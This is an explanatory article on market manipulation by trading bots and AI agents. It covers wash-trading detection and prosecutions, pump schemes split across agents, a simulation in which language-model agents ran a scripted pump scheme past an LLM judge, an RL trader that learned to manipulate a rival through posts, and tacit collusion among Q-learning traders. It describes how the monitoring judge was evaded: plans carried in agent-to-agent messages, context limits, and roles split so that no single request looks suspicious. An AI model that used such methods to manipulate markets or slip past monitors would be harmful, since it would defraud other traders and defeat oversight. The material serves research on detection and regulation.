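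A detection method can flag no wash trading in a market where it occurred. Chaos Labs, a crypto research firm, had concluded that around a third of the volume in Polymarket's 2024 presidential market was wash trading. Sirolly and colleagues' method flagged none in the three largest markets, all about that election and its aftermath, because no threshold separated suspicious wallets from the rest well enough. Wash traders there may have been too intermixed with ordinary traders for the method to distinguish them.

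### The NexFundAI cases

In the American criminal cases, the people running the bots explained the scheme to investigators, who did not have to infer it from a graph. The FBI had created a company and token called NexFundAI, and its supposed promoters asked market makers for help. In October 2024, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Massachusetts announced charges against 18 people and firms in *Eighteen Individuals and Entities Charged in International Operation Targeting Widespread Fraud*. Prosecutors accused three market makers, ZM Quant, CLS Global and MyTrade, of wash trading or conspiring to wash trade for NexFundAI, and a fourth, Gotbit, of a similar scheme for other clients. ZM Quant's employees allegedly offered ten or twenty trades a minute and said they used several wallets so that the trading would not look fake.

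MyTrade's clients could use a web page to enter the daily volume they wanted, according to *Founder of Cryptocurrency Financial Services Firm "MyTrade" Pleads Guilty to Market Manipulation*, the same office's announcement later that month. The founder, Liu Zhou, agreed to shut down bots that had traded about 60 cryptocurrencies. CLS Global pleaded guilty in January 2025. One of its employees had told the supposed clients that the firm's algorithm traded with itself "from multiple wallets so it's not visible", the office reported in *Cryptocurrency Financial Services Firm Sentenced for Cryptocurrency "Wash Trading"*. In April the court ordered the firm to pay $428,059 and barred it from American crypto markets for three years.

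Gotbit's founder, Aleksei Andriunin, received eight months in prison in June 2025, and the firm forfeited about $23 million and had to close (*Cryptocurrency Financial Services Firm "Gotbit" and Founder Sentenced for Market Manipulation*). In March 2026, the US Internal Revenue Service announced the next group of cases, against ten executives and employees of Gotbit, Vortex, Antier and Contrarian, in *Ten foreign nationals charged in an international operation targeting cryptocurrency market manipulation*. The FBI had created several more tokens for that operation. Two of the ten had already pleaded guilty and been sentenced, and three others had just arrived from Singapore to face charges that remained unproven.

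The graph methods might not have caught the NexFundAI trades. The token traded on Uniswap, where people buy from and sell to a shared pool of tokens instead of trading with each other. If one wallet buys 100 tokens from the pool and another sells 100 to it a second later, the graph connects each wallet only to the pool, as it does for every honest trader. An investigator can still look for matching amounts, shared funding or regular timing. *From Viral to Void* (2026), a study of token scams, notes that the gaps between honest trades vary widely, while bots that inflate volume often trade at nearly constant intervals. But a bot with random delays would avoid that test.

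Despite NexFundAI's name, the announcements describe bots, code and algorithms that generate volume on request, and none mentions a language-model agent. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security for language-model agents that handle money, treats market manipulation as one of the main threats from such agents but excludes bots with fixed rules from its definition of an autonomous agent. As of December 2026, there appears to be no documented case of language-model agents wash trading in a real market. Simple bots already wash trade cheaply. A language model could vary the trading pattern and supply a sensible reason for each order, which would matter most on a platform that reviews those reasons.

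### When two agents of one firm meet by accident

A firm can also trade with itself unintentionally. Suppose one of its agents buys shares that are rising and another sells shares that have risen too fast. After a sudden jump, the first agent bids $100 for 100 shares, the second offers 100 at the same price, and the exchange matches them. Both agents' stated reasons are true and nobody planned the trade, but it has the same effect on the market as a wash trade.

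Guidance from the American exchange operator CME Group, which Victor and Weintraud cite, defines a wash trade as a purchase and sale between accounts with the same owner, made with the intention of avoiding real market risk. An accidental trade between two such accounts lacks that intention. The trade record may look identical in both cases, but the frequency of these trades can help to tell them apart. If the second agent accounts for 2% of all sales in the share, it should supply roughly 2% of the first agent's purchases by chance. Agents whose strategies react to the same price jumps will trade with each other more often than that, but 60% would need another explanation.

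Many exchanges try to block such trades through self-match prevention. If an incoming order would trade with a waiting order from the same account, the exchange cancels at least one of them. This stops the firm's accidental trade only if both agents use one account or the exchange knows that their accounts belong together. Polymarket has blocked wallets from trading with themselves since April 2023, but the surge in likely wash trading more than a year later was between different wallets. IDEX advertised a similar block, yet Victor and Weintraud found accounts trading with themselves in May 2020.

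An exchange that knew who owned A, B and C could block every trade in the ring. Identity checks help with this. IDEX introduced them in July 2019, and its wash trading dropped at about the same time, although traders were also moving to newer exchanges such as Uniswap. But identity checks do not link three friends who each open an account and agree to trade in a circle. Victor and Weintraud also considered limiting how often the same two accounts may trade. Such a limit could block honest trades in a small market, and a larger ring could evade it. Twenty accounts form 190 pairs, so they could make 1,900 trades with only ten between any two.

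## Pump schemes divided among agents

The accounts in a wash-trading ring all do much the same thing, but in a pump scheme some accounts can move the price at a small loss while others take the profit. Joseph Taub, an American stock trader, ran a scheme like this by hand, long before AI agents could have run the accounts.

### Helper accounts and winner accounts

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued Taub and his partner, Elazar Shmalo, in December 2016. The SEC's *Complaint* (2016) alleges that they used at least 36 accounts at nine brokers to manipulate prices about 23,000 times in two years, for a profit of more than $26 million. An episode usually took less than five minutes. "Helper" accounts pushed the price with orders of 100 to 400 shares, and a "winner" account traded much larger amounts at the resulting prices.

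One episode in a Nasdaq stock, on 8 January 2015, went as follows:

1. A helper offered 2,500 shares at lower and lower prices. It sold only 100 of them, but the best asking price in the market fell from $69.73 to $69.50.
2. The winner bought 7,200 shares at $69.44 to $69.49, while the helper kept offering small amounts.
3. Two helpers placed 17 buy orders, mostly at rising prices. They bought 800 shares, and the best bid rose from $69.38 to $69.88.
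4. The winner sold its 7,200 shares at $69.80 to $69.94. The helpers then sold the few shares they still held.

The accounts together made about $3,024 in under three minutes. The helpers' orders made it look as if demand was changing, so nobody had to recommend the stock.

Viewed alone, the winner looked like a skilled short-term trader. The helpers looked worse because they cancelled many orders and usually lost a little money. Taub and Shmalo almost always kept the two kinds of account at different clearing firms, the companies that settle trades, which hid the connection.

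The brokers noticed the cancelled orders. In February 2015, one warned Shmalo that he was creating false demand. He apologised and said he had not known his trading would look that way. Another broker had closed at least six of Taub's accounts in September 2014, after they had made about $9.9 million. Shmalo opened an account there in January 2015 and made about $328,000 before the broker closed that one too. Checks on single accounts caught part of the misconduct, but the scheme could continue through other accounts.

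Taub pleaded guilty to securities fraud and conspiracy in July 2020. He received 18 months in prison and had to forfeit $17.1 million, as the SEC (2020) announced that December.

### Four parts, four ordinary reasons

Li and colleagues, drawing on earlier research into crypto schemes, divide a pump scheme into accumulation, promotion, outside buying and the organiser's exit. A different agent can handle each part. Suppose one person owns agents A, B and C and divides among them the earlier $600 pump scheme, in which the price starts at $100 and rises by one cent per share of net buying.

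| Part | Agent | Action | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulation | A | Buys 300 shares at $103 | "The company is cheap for its earnings." |
| Promotion | B | Posts that the share is rising | "I report unusual price moves." |
| Outside buying | Other people's agents | Buy 500 shares at $108 | "The price is rising and the mood is good." |
| Exit | C | Borrows 300 shares and sells them at $105 | "The price has risen too fast." |

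The owner now has 300 shares in A's account and owes 300 in C's. If the price rises by a dollar, A gains $300 and C loses $300. These cancel out, so the owner's $600 profit is locked in. The outside buyers are already down $1,500. A has only bought and C has only sold, so neither account shows the usual pattern of buying, waiting for the followers and selling to them. Someone who compared A with C might ask why one owner treats the share as both cheap and expensive, but many firms run strategies that take opposite positions.

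The outside buyers don't need to know about the scheme. Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, put language-model agents in a simulated market and found that the agents gave extra weight to recent price movements and expected them to continue. An agent with that habit will buy into a pump and explain its purchase honestly. Some newer reasoning models seem to trade on an asset's underlying value instead, which would leave the organiser with fewer outside buyers.

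### A scripted scheme on a virtual exchange

Li and colleagues had ten agents, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, act out all four parts on a simulated crypto exchange. A "whale" (a trader with a lot of money) and a market maker started with $500,000 each, a promoter with $20,000 and three retail traders with $10,000 each. The other four were an arbitrageur, an insider, a short seller and a trader who tried to profit from rivals' forced sales. The agents could trade three established cryptocurrencies at replayed historical prices, which their orders did not affect. They could also launch their own tokens, whose prices responded to trading.

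The scheme came from the agents' instructions. The whale had instructions to launch a token, recruit the promoter, attract retail buyers and plan an exit, with MOON as an example name. The promoter had instructions to buy, spread enthusiasm and get out early, and the retail traders had instructions to trust confident posts and rising prices. The agents chose only the wording, timing and individual trades. The experiment can therefore show what a check of single requests misses, but not whether models would invent a pump scheme.

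The eight runs each lasted 72 cycles, with one turn per agent in each cycle. Four runs used rising prices and four used falling ones. In two runs of each group, a wallet screened every financial request before it reached the exchange, but messages between agents bypassed the wallet. A language model acted as the judge and could allow, flag or block a request. A flag recorded a suspicion but did not stop the request. The judge received the request, the agent's memory, up to five of the agent's earlier messages and some hints from fixed rules, but not the agent's assigned role or what the other agents had written.

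Li and colleagues reconstructed in detail one launch from a run in which prices rose. The whale was called GoldenWhale, the promoter CryptoGuru and one of the retail traders HappyTrader.

| Cycle | Event | Verdict | MOON held afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GoldenWhale launches MOON and privately asks CryptoGuru to promote it | Flag | 35.01 million |
| 2 | CryptoGuru buys, publicly predicts a three- to fivefold rise and privately plans to exit in cycle 5 | Flag | 0.95 million |
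| 2 | HappyTrader buys, citing CryptoGuru's analysis | Allow | 1.77 million |
| 3 | CryptoGuru and GoldenWhale try to sell and announce that they have sold | Block (both) | Unchanged |
| 3 | HappyTrader sees the announcements and sells half | Flag | 0.89 million |
| 49–52 | GoldenWhale tries to sell four times | Block (all four) | Unchanged |
| 53 | GoldenWhale tries again | Flag | 0 |

GoldenWhale's cash rose by about $17,000 in cycle 53. The logs do not link each request to a particular trade, but the flagged request very probably triggered the sale of all GoldenWhale's holdings. Blocking the previous four attempts only delayed the sale.

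It is less clear that anyone lost money. HappyTrader's cash fell by about $4,000 when it bought and rose by about $4,100 when it sold half. If both changes came from trading MOON, HappyTrader had already recovered what it paid. Li and colleagues therefore claim only to have found the pattern of a pump scheme, not proof that it harmed anyone.

A better check of GoldenWhale alone could have caught this plan, because GoldenWhale had described it in a message to CryptoGuru. By cycle 53, that message was probably no longer among the five the judge could see. Li and colleagues suggest that a blocked request should stay in the case and count against later attempts, including those with other assets or trading partners. This would have helped here, but if an owner gave each agent its part separately, no agent would need to send a message describing the plan.

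Across the four runs with a wallet, the judge reviewed 5,435 requests and classified 2,878 as suspected abuse of some kind. It blocked 503 of these, flagged 2,109 and allowed 266.

| Suspected abuse | Requests | Blocked | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump scheme | 452 | 207 | 45.8% |
| Draining a token's market | 509 | 138 | 27.1% |
| Deceptive messages | 156 | 20 | 12.8% |
| Coordinated manipulation | 961 | 108 | 11.2% |
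| Wash trading | 745 | 30 | 4.0% |
| Fake orders (spoofing) | 41 | 0 | 0% |
| Trading ahead of others' orders | 14 | 0 | 0% |

Li and colleagues attribute the differences to what the judge could see in one request. A single request reveals a lot when an organiser tries to sell its own token, but less about coordination, which depends on what other agents do. Their explanation is plausible, but the same judge chose both the category and the verdict, so the shares do not measure how often it was right. It also flagged 39% of all requests, which would be far too many for a human reviewer to follow up.

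The wallet may still have made the scheme less profitable. With rising prices, the whale's account grew by 5.2% and 8.5% in the two runs with a wallet, and by 28.0% and 65.1% in the two without. Two runs of each kind are too few to show that the wallet caused the difference, especially since the rankings of the ten agents changed almost completely between repeated runs.

### A trader that also writes the posts

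One agent can also do both the trading and the promotion. Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, let a reinforcement-learning trader choose how many shares to buy or sell and what sentiment to express about the stock, from extremely negative to extremely positive. A Llama language model turned that sentiment and some recent orders into a social-media post. A second trader read a sample of posts about once a minute and bought if the sentiment was positive or sold if it was negative.

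The reinforcement-learning trader's only goal was to increase the value of its portfolio, and it had no information about what its controls did. Both traders traded in a simulated market that replayed real Nasdaq orders for eight stocks and one fund. The learning trader made an average of about $533 per session when it could not post and $803 when it could, an increase of 50%. Its profit rose for seven of the nine securities. The other trader's average loss grew by 14%. Byrd concludes that the learning trader had learned to manipulate the other trader through its posts.

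The result is suggestive but needs more support. The second trader lost only about $2.50 more per session, so nearly all of the extra $270 must have come from the replayed orders. The posts could have helped indirectly if the second trader's buying and selling moved the price at which those orders were filled. But profits varied widely, with standard deviations above $1,300 for seven of the nine securities. If the 180 trials of each version were independent, the difference would have a standard error of about $200, so chance could explain it. Comparing the two versions on the same stock and day might give a clearer answer.

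Byrd also measured these profits on the same hour of data the agent had trained on. In an earlier test without posts, average profit fell from more than $500 on the training hour to about $20 on a later half-hour. Manipulation might transfer to new days better than ordinary price prediction, but this experiment did not test that.

A reviewer with access to both controls could check whether the agent posted optimism just before it sold. If a separate agent wrote the posts, the trader's orders and reasons would not show when the optimistic posts appeared. Either way, the posts would be a poor guide to the trader's reasons, because Llama, which wrote them, received only the mood and recent market orders. One post described its author as "shorting big time" (betting on a fall) while waiting for the price to bounce.

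### Planning agents that create a bubble together

Planning agents can influence other agents through prices alone, rather than through words as in Byrd's experiment, and several can learn to do this together without exchanging messages. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) summarises simulations of this from a working paper by Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji. The three had previously studied Q-learning agents that learn to hold back their trading.

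Goldstein, in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, calls those earlier agents reactive because they adjust their estimates based on the results of past orders. The newer agents also plan, anticipating how an order will change the situation they face later. A reactive agent might find that buying above an asset's true value usually loses money, but a planning agent can accept that loss if the purchase will attract followers it can sell to at a higher price.

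The simulated market contains three main kinds of trader besides the market maker:

- A few informed speculators know about changes in the asset's true value. The planning agents take this role.
- Feedback traders buy because the price has risen and sell because it has fallen.
- Arbitrageurs trade against mispricing, but they face constraints and cannot correct all of it.

When good news raises the asset's true value, the planning agents buy heavily at the same time and push the price above that value. The feedback traders follow. The planners then sell together, and the price falls back towards the true value in what Goldstein (2026) calls a "crash-like reversal". The planners can do the reverse after bad news. They profit at the feedback traders' expense, and the market becomes more volatile.

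Coordinating a bubble is harder than the collusion the three had studied before. With the same price rule as in the earlier example, suppose A and B each buy 200 shares at $104 and followers buy 600, which takes the price to $110. If A and B sell together, they get $106 a share and make $400 each. If A sells slightly earlier, it gets $108 a share and makes $800, while B still gets $106. B has the same incentive to sell first. If each keeps trying to sell before the other, they eventually sell before the followers arrive, get $100 a share and lose $800 each.

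Dou calls this problem time inconsistency, meaning that a plan that suits every agent at the start no longer suits each of them once the bubble is large. Enforcement is also a problem, because if no large bubble forms, the others have little way to punish an agent that abandons the plan. In the simulations, the planning agents overcame both problems by learning rules that respond when the price crosses certain levels. They could not communicate and were not told to cooperate.

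This happened when feedback trading was strong. With few followers, the planners would have nobody to sell to at the inflated price. Arbitrageurs with plenty of capital should also make a bubble harder to create, since they would sell into it.

The economic idea is older than AI trading. According to *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026), De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann showed that rational speculators may amplify the trades of people who follow prices. The 2026 paper derives a similar result for learning agents on a crypto exchange where a formula sets the price. The simulations by Dou, Goldstein and Ji also show that several agents can discover such a strategy independently and keep to it.

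Goldstein considers the results credible for real markets because algorithms, unlike people, do not know that they are in an experiment. That removes one concern, but the rest of the market is still a model. Real momentum traders might change their approach after repeated losses, and a real speculator would face rivals with different algorithms. Goldstein illustrates the pattern with a single price path and gives no profit figures, so it is hard to judge how much the planners gain.

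If each agent also gave a reason for its trades, a reviewer checking the agents one at a time would find little to object to. An agent could truthfully say while buying that good news had arrived and the price was rising, and could later say, when selling, that the price was too high. A reviewer who knew the asset's true value might ask why an informed agent had bought above it, but many honest traders also do this because they expect the price to keep rising.

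### The crash of the crypto agent tokens

Real tokens linked to AI agents have followed a pattern that looks like a pump scheme from outside. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) studied crypto projects that present themselves as AI investors. Many sell their own token to the public and keep a separate pool of assets, the treasury, for the agent to invest. The tokens' total value peaked in January 2025. The tokens then fell by an average of 93% from their highs (range 88% to 99%). Solana, the cryptocurrency of the blockchain that most of them used, fell by at most 54% over the study period.

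The treasuries explain little of the tokens' prices. For example, Axelrod's token reached a total value of $22.7 million, while its treasury never held more than $2,244. Most buyers of such tokens were betting that others would pay more for them later, much like followers in a pump scheme.

By late February 2026, 925,323 wallets holding tokens from 11 projects had lost a combined $191.7 million, and 62% of the wallets had lost money. The top 1% of profitable wallets had made 81.4% of all gains. About $166 million of the combined loss came from one project, Aiccelerate DAO, which had fewer than 10,000 of the wallets. The total is also uncertain because the method counts any tokens that arrive in a wallet as a purchase at that day's price, so someone who received free tokens near the peak would appear to have taken a large loss.

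Yu and colleagues compare the tokens' rise and fall to known pump schemes but attribute it to hype about AI rather than to organisers coordinating in chat groups. They also compare the concentration of gains among a few wallets to the payoffs of a Ponzi scheme, but call the comparison "descriptive rather than accusatory". Early buyers can profit from later buyers' losses without any plan between them. The tokens also peaked at around the same time, which suggests shared enthusiasm more than a separate scheme behind each one.

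The agents may not have done much of the trading. Of ten projects that Yu and colleagues examined closely, only three actively traded pooled money, and public records could not show whether software or a person had started each of those trades. To prove that a pump scheme took place, an investigator would need to know who held the tokens before the promotion began, whether those holders sold together, and who paid for the promotion.

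## Tacit collusion among reinforcement-learning traders

Tacit collusion needs only traders who hold back, whereas a pump scheme needs followers who buy at the inflated price. A cartel of A and B, for example, would hold back by buying 150 shares each instead of 200. In several simulated markets, learning agents ended up doing this although nobody told them to cooperate and they could not send messages. Some trade more after a rival has traded too much, which makes overtrading unprofitable. Others have never learned that trading more would increase their profits.

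### The Kyle market

Much of this research starts from a model that the economist Albert Kyle published in 1985. In each round, an asset has a value *v*, measured from what the market expected, so a *v* of 2 means that the asset is worth 2 more than expected. The informed traders know *v* and order a multiple of it. They buy after good news, sell after bad news and trade more when the news is bigger. Noise traders add a random order *u*. The market maker sees only the total and sets the price, also measured from the expected value, in proportion to it:

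price = λ × (informed orders + *u*)

Lambda (λ) is the price impact of one unit. An informed trader earns a margin of *v* − price on each unit it orders, so a larger order earns the margin on more units but makes it smaller.

Suppose there are two informed traders, and the asset's value and the noise orders each have a standard deviation of 1. If the traders compete and the market maker sets the price at its best estimate of *v*, λ is √2/3, or about 0.47. λ stays at this value in the numbers below, so that only the traders' behaviour changes.

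If the rival orders *r*, a trader's most profitable order is (*v* − λ*r*)/2λ. When both traders follow this rule, each orders *v*/3λ, or 0.71*v*. A cartel would choose the most profitable total order, *v*/2λ, and split it, so each trader would order 0.53*v*.

| | Own order | Rival's order | Average price | Own average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 0.71*v* | 0.71*v* | 0.67*v* | 0.236*v*² |
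| Cartel | 0.53*v* | 0.53*v* | 0.50*v* | 0.265*v*² |
| Breaking ranks | 0.80*v* | 0.53*v* | 0.63*v* | 0.298*v*² |

Each cartel member earns 12.5% more than it would under competition. A trader that deviates from the cartel earns 12.5% more than its cartel profit, while its rival earns 25% less than that profit. The earlier example with the $100 share is the same market with a *v* of $6 and a λ of one cent, so its profits of $400, $450 and $506.25 have the same proportions.

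Whether breaking ranks pays in the long run depends on what happens next. Suppose that both traders go back to competing forever after one of them cheats. The cheat gains 1/8 of a cartel share once and then loses 1/9 of a cartel share in every later round. How much those later losses matter depends on the discount factor δ, which is the value today of one unit of profit in the next round. Cheating does not pay if

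1/8 ≤ 1/9 × δ/(1 − δ)

which means that δ must be at least 9/17, or about 0.53. This is the threshold for news of typical size. If *v* is 2, the gain from cheating today is four times as large but the expected future losses are the same, so δ must be at least 9/11, or about 0.82.

The calculation also assumes that the rival notices cheating, but in the Kyle market the rival sees only the price. When *v* is 1, cheating raises the price by 0.125, while noise orders move it up or down with a standard deviation of 0.47. Halving the size of the noise orders would not make cheating easier to detect, because the market maker would learn more from each order, so λ would double and the noise in the price would stay the same.

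### Q-learning

Dou and colleagues replaced the informed traders with Q-learning agents, which are not given λ and use the table of estimated profits described earlier. The table covers 3,100 situations, which combine 31 levels of the last price, 10 of the last value and 10 of the present value. Each situation has 15 possible orders, so the table has 46,500 cells.

After each round, the agent updates the cell it has just used:

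new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

The learning rate α sets how far one result moves an estimate. Dou and colleagues set α at 0.01 and δ at 0.95. Suppose a cell holds an estimate of 1,000, the agent earns 54, and the best estimate for the next situation is 1,040. The result is worth 54 + 0.95 × 1,040 = 1,042, so the estimate moves one hundredth of the way from 1,000 to 1,042, which makes it 1,000.42.

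The last term of the formula lets an agent learn that an order affects later profits. If a large order tends to move the price to a level where later profits are poor, the agent's estimate of that order's value falls, even when the order itself made money. The agent needs no information about why profits are poor at that price.

The agent occasionally places random orders, which let it check whether its other estimates are wrong. In the main simulations, it tries each of the 15 orders at random about 1.3 million times before the random trials gradually stop.

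### A market where prices can reveal a cheat

Dou and colleagues added a group of investors who ignore news, buying when the price is below its long-run average and selling when it is above. They also had the market maker aim for both an accurate price and a small inventory. When these investors respond strongly to the price, the market maker can pass most orders on to them, and it sets the price mainly to balance buying and selling.

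This makes λ almost independent of the noise. In the main simulations, the investors trade 500 units for every unit the price moves, so λ is about 1/500. If the noise orders have a standard deviation of 0.1, they move the price by only 0.0002, and a cheat that moves it by 0.125 stands out. If their standard deviation is 100, they move the price by 0.2, which is enough to hide the cheat.

The baseline market had two informed agents. For each setting, Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 separate sessions and stopped a session only when no agent had changed its strategy for a million rounds. Average profits were above the competitive benchmark at every noise level. The collusion index was high at low noise, fell as noise increased, and rose again at high noise. The index of about 0.75 given earlier is the average at a noise level of 0.1.

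### Punishment through the price

Green and Porter showed in 1984 that, in theory, traders can collude without seeing each other's orders if they treat an unusual price as evidence of cheating and respond with a spell of full competition. This price-trigger strategy can set off competition even when no one has cheated, because an innocent shock can also move the price past the trigger.

The agents behaved this way when noise was low. After training, Dou and colleagues forced one of two agents to trade more aggressively for a single round. That agent earned more than usual, and the other earned less. In the next round both agents traded aggressively, which moved the price against them and cut both their profits. The response was much weaker one round later, and then both agents returned to their cautious orders.

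In a related test, an unexpected noise order moved the price while both agents behaved as usual. A shock equal to 0.25% of an agent's typical order had no effect on the next round. Shocks of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all led to a similar increase in trading. A threshold would produce this pattern, whereas agents that reacted in proportion to the price would have responded more to the larger shocks.

The most convincing test removed the last price from the agents' tables and trained them again. Without it, the agents could no longer respond to a suspicious price, and the collusion index fell to zero. High profits in this market therefore depended on the agents being able to react to one another through the price.

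The agents get there in stages:

1. Early in training, most orders are random. Large orders do well against rivals that trade at random, so they receive high estimates.
2. As random orders become rarer, all the agents choose large orders at once. The price follows the asset's value closely, profits are poor and the estimates for large orders gradually fall.
3. Eventually, small orders have the higher estimates in situations where the last price moved only moderately with the last value. When all the agents choose small orders there, the next price also moves moderately, so the same kind of situation comes up again. Profits are good, and the estimates for small orders rise further.
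4. In situations where the last price moved strongly, large orders keep the highest estimates. The agents therefore trade aggressively after a large price move, which works as a punishment although no agent has a concept of one.

As in the worked example, patience matters. The collusion index rose as δ increased from 0.05 to 0.95. Giving the agents a longer memory of past prices and values also strengthened collusion.

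These agents don't state reasons that a reviewer could check, but a reviewer with access to one trained agent could feed it invented prices and see whether it trades more after a large move, much as Lee and Park suggested for pricing agents. If it does, that would be a reason to look further, although an honest momentum trader might respond similarly.

### Learning from bad luck

When noise is high, the same test shows no punishment. Dou and colleagues again forced one agent to trade more for a round, and it again gained at its rival's expense. The rival carried on as before, and the deviating agent returned to its old order in the next round, as a single gain had not changed its strategy.

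The cause is a bias in how the agents learn. Suppose a large order earns 52 on average and a small one 50, and an agent has learned both figures correctly. To keep the arithmetic short, this example sets the learning rate α to 0.1 and ignores future profits. If noise traders happen to buy when the agent places a large order, they push up the price it pays, and it might lose 98. Its estimate for the large order then falls to 37, so it switches to the small one. The estimate stays at 37 unless the agent tries a large order again at random.

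If the noise traders sell instead, the agent might earn 202, which raises its estimate for the large order to 67. This is equally wrong, but the agent now keeps choosing the large order, and later results bring the estimate back towards 52. An estimate that bad luck has made too low tends to last.

This affects large orders more because noise in the price applies to every unit. The agents end up rejecting orders that would have been profitable, which Dou and colleagues call over-pruning. When every agent makes this mistake, they all trade cautiously and earn more than they would under competition. More noise makes the mistake more common, which explains why the collusion index rises again in noisy markets. Changing δ makes little difference because the agents are not forgoing immediate profit to avoid later punishment.

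Dou and colleagues call the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". A reviewer would find the second harder to challenge. If an agent of the second kind could explain itself, it might say that large orders had lost money in the past, and its trading record would support that. Testing it with invented prices would not reveal a punishment, because it does not use one.

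In a further set of simulations, the investors who ignore news traded only 5 units for every unit that the price moved. Dou and colleagues argue that the market maker then concentrates on accurate pricing, as in Kyle's original market, so the price cannot support punishment at any noise level. They found only over-pruning in these simulations, even with noise of 0.1. By their own pricing formula, however, this market maker still gives the information in the orders a weight of only 0.4%. The market is therefore almost equivalent to the main one with noise of 10, a noise level between the ranges where each mechanism dominated. The theoretical argument may well be right, but these simulations do not test it closely.

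### What other traders lose

When informed traders hold back, the price reflects less of what they know. In the worked example, it reflects two thirds of the news under competition and half under a cartel. Dou and colleagues measure a price's informativeness as the ratio of the variance of informed orders to that of noise orders. In the example, this ratio falls from 2 under competition to 1.125 under the cartel, or by 44%. In their simulations, more collusion went with less informative prices, larger pricing errors and lower liquidity, whichever mechanism produced the collusion. Lower liquidity here means that a noise order leaves the market maker with a larger inventory.

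Which traders lose money depends on the level of noise in the market. With low noise in the main simulations, each agent earned about 54 per round, and the investors who ignored news lost about 108. They would have lost about 98 to competing traders, so collusion accounts for about a tenth of their losses. With noise of 100, these investors lost 88 and the noise traders lost 20. With noise of 250, the investors made a small profit and the noise traders lost about 125. The market maker roughly broke even in all three cases.

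If price impact stays fixed, a cartel of two informed traders earns 12.5% more than it would under competition, a cartel of five earns 80% more, and a cartel of nine earns 178% more. In the simulations, the collusion index generally fell as the number of agents increased from two to nine, but a larger group can have a lower index and still make a larger percentage gain.

### Learning market makers

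Informed traders compete by ordering more, whereas market makers compete by offering better prices. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets*, Colliard, Foucault and Lovo (2025) tested whether Q-learning agents would learn to compete on price.

In each round, a client asked two market-making agents for a price at which to buy one share. The share was worth either 0 or 4, with equal probability, and the client valued it at that amount plus a random personal need with a standard deviation of 5. The client bought from the cheaper agent if the price was below this valuation, and the agents shared the sale if their prices were equal. Clients were more likely to buy when the share was worth 4, which is when the seller did worst. An agent therefore had to charge more than the average value of 2 to break even, and the competitive price was 2.68.

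After a million clients, the two agents had settled on the same price as each other in all 1,000 experiments. That price was always above the competitive one and averaged 4.97. The average markup over the share's average value was about 2.97, more than four times the competitive markup of 0.68.

Either agent could have earned more by undercutting the other. If both charge 5, each earns an average of 0.30 per client, but an agent that dropped its price to 4.90 would win every sale and earn an average of 0.59. This gain was hard to detect because profits varied so much from client to client. At 4.90, about 70% of clients would still buy nothing, about 21% would bring a profit of 0.90 and about 8% would bring 4.90. Each agent tried each of the 139 possible prices at random only about 90 times, and its rival was changing its price in the meantime. When Colliard and colleagues fixed the rival's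 price at 5, the other agent learned to charge 4.90 after about 46,000 clients on average.

These agents could not have punished each other, because their tables contained no information about past rounds. Colliard and colleagues therefore reject tacit collusion as an explanation. Markups rose when profits were noisier and fell when there were more market makers. Prices became much more competitive if the agents never stopped experimenting.

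However, a firm might not want its agent to experiment that much. Random prices cost money, and an agent that learns to undercut its rival eventually causes the rival to cut its price too. When Colliard and colleagues let the firms choose how much their agents experimented, the firms chose low levels of experimentation. Although the agents do not anticipate each other's reactions, their owners may when they choose the settings.

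The agents' markups also rise when costs rise but don't fall when costs fall, a pattern investigators could look for in real prices. When Colliard and colleagues made the share's value more volatile after training, which raised the market makers' costs, the markup rose from about 3 to nearly 4 within a few hundred clients. It did not change when they made the value less volatile. An agent tries another price when its current one starts to look worse than the alternatives. Higher costs have that effect, but lower costs make the current price look even better.

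Cartea, Chang and Penalva (2022), in *Algorithmic Collusion in Electronic Markets*, approached the same problem mathematically. In their model, market makers post offers to sell without seeing their rivals' prices, and a small delay can cause a worse offer to trade first. They approximated the learning process with differential equations, rather than relying only on simulations, to show where the agents end up from each starting point.

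The result depends on the tick size, the smallest step by which a price can change. With a large tick, a market maker must give up a lot of profit to undercut its rival, so more than one price can be stable even when market makers compete. Several learning methods settled on one of these stable prices, often one of the more profitable, which Cartea and colleagues call tacit collusion. A smaller tick limits the excess profit but slows learning. Q-learning was worse for the market's customers because it often settled on prices above all the stable ones. With Q-learning, one market maker also tended to earn less than the other and not switch to a price that would have earned it more.

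Colliard and colleagues found that a smaller tick lowered the markup when each price got equally many trials, in line with the result of Cartea and colleagues. When the total number of trials stayed the same, cutting the tick from 1 to 0.1 made their agents less competitive, but it also gave them more prices to test.

The studies of traders and market makers both found that Q-learning agents can, without communicating, earn more than competition would allow. The over-pruning found by Dou and colleagues resembles the failure to undercut in the market-making experiments, because in both cases noisy profits hide the benefit of competing harder. Only the traders in low-noise markets learned the kind of punishment that economists usually associate with collusion.

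Reinforcement-learning traders do not always learn to collude. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making* (2025), one market-making agent won business from a rival and narrowed the average gap between buying and selling prices. It trained in a zero-sum setting, where its gain was the rival's loss, so the two had no joint profit to protect. Another agent in the study pursued its own profit and also won a dominant share of the market, but it hurt the others' results less. Such agents may raise more concern about dominance than about collusion.

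### Is it collusion?

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Aaron Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion" because the abstract of the paper by Dou and colleagues rules out agreement, communication and intent. He asks, "How can you have secret agreements without agreements?" and counts 322 uses of the word and its variants in the paper.

Dou and colleagues define collusion by behaviour alone, so their definition can apply to software without a theory of the software's intent. Its weakness is that it also covers traders that only share a mistake. Brown's objection seems right for the high-noise markets, where an agent holds back regardless of what its rival does.

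Ordinary caution is a less persuasive explanation for the low-noise markets. Traders do hold back to limit their price impact, but the competitive order of 0.71*v* already allows for that. Cutting the order further, towards 0.53*v*, costs a trader money in the current round and is profitable only because the rival would respond to a larger order. Removing the past price from the agents' tables removed the extra profit, which would not happen if the agents were only being cautious.

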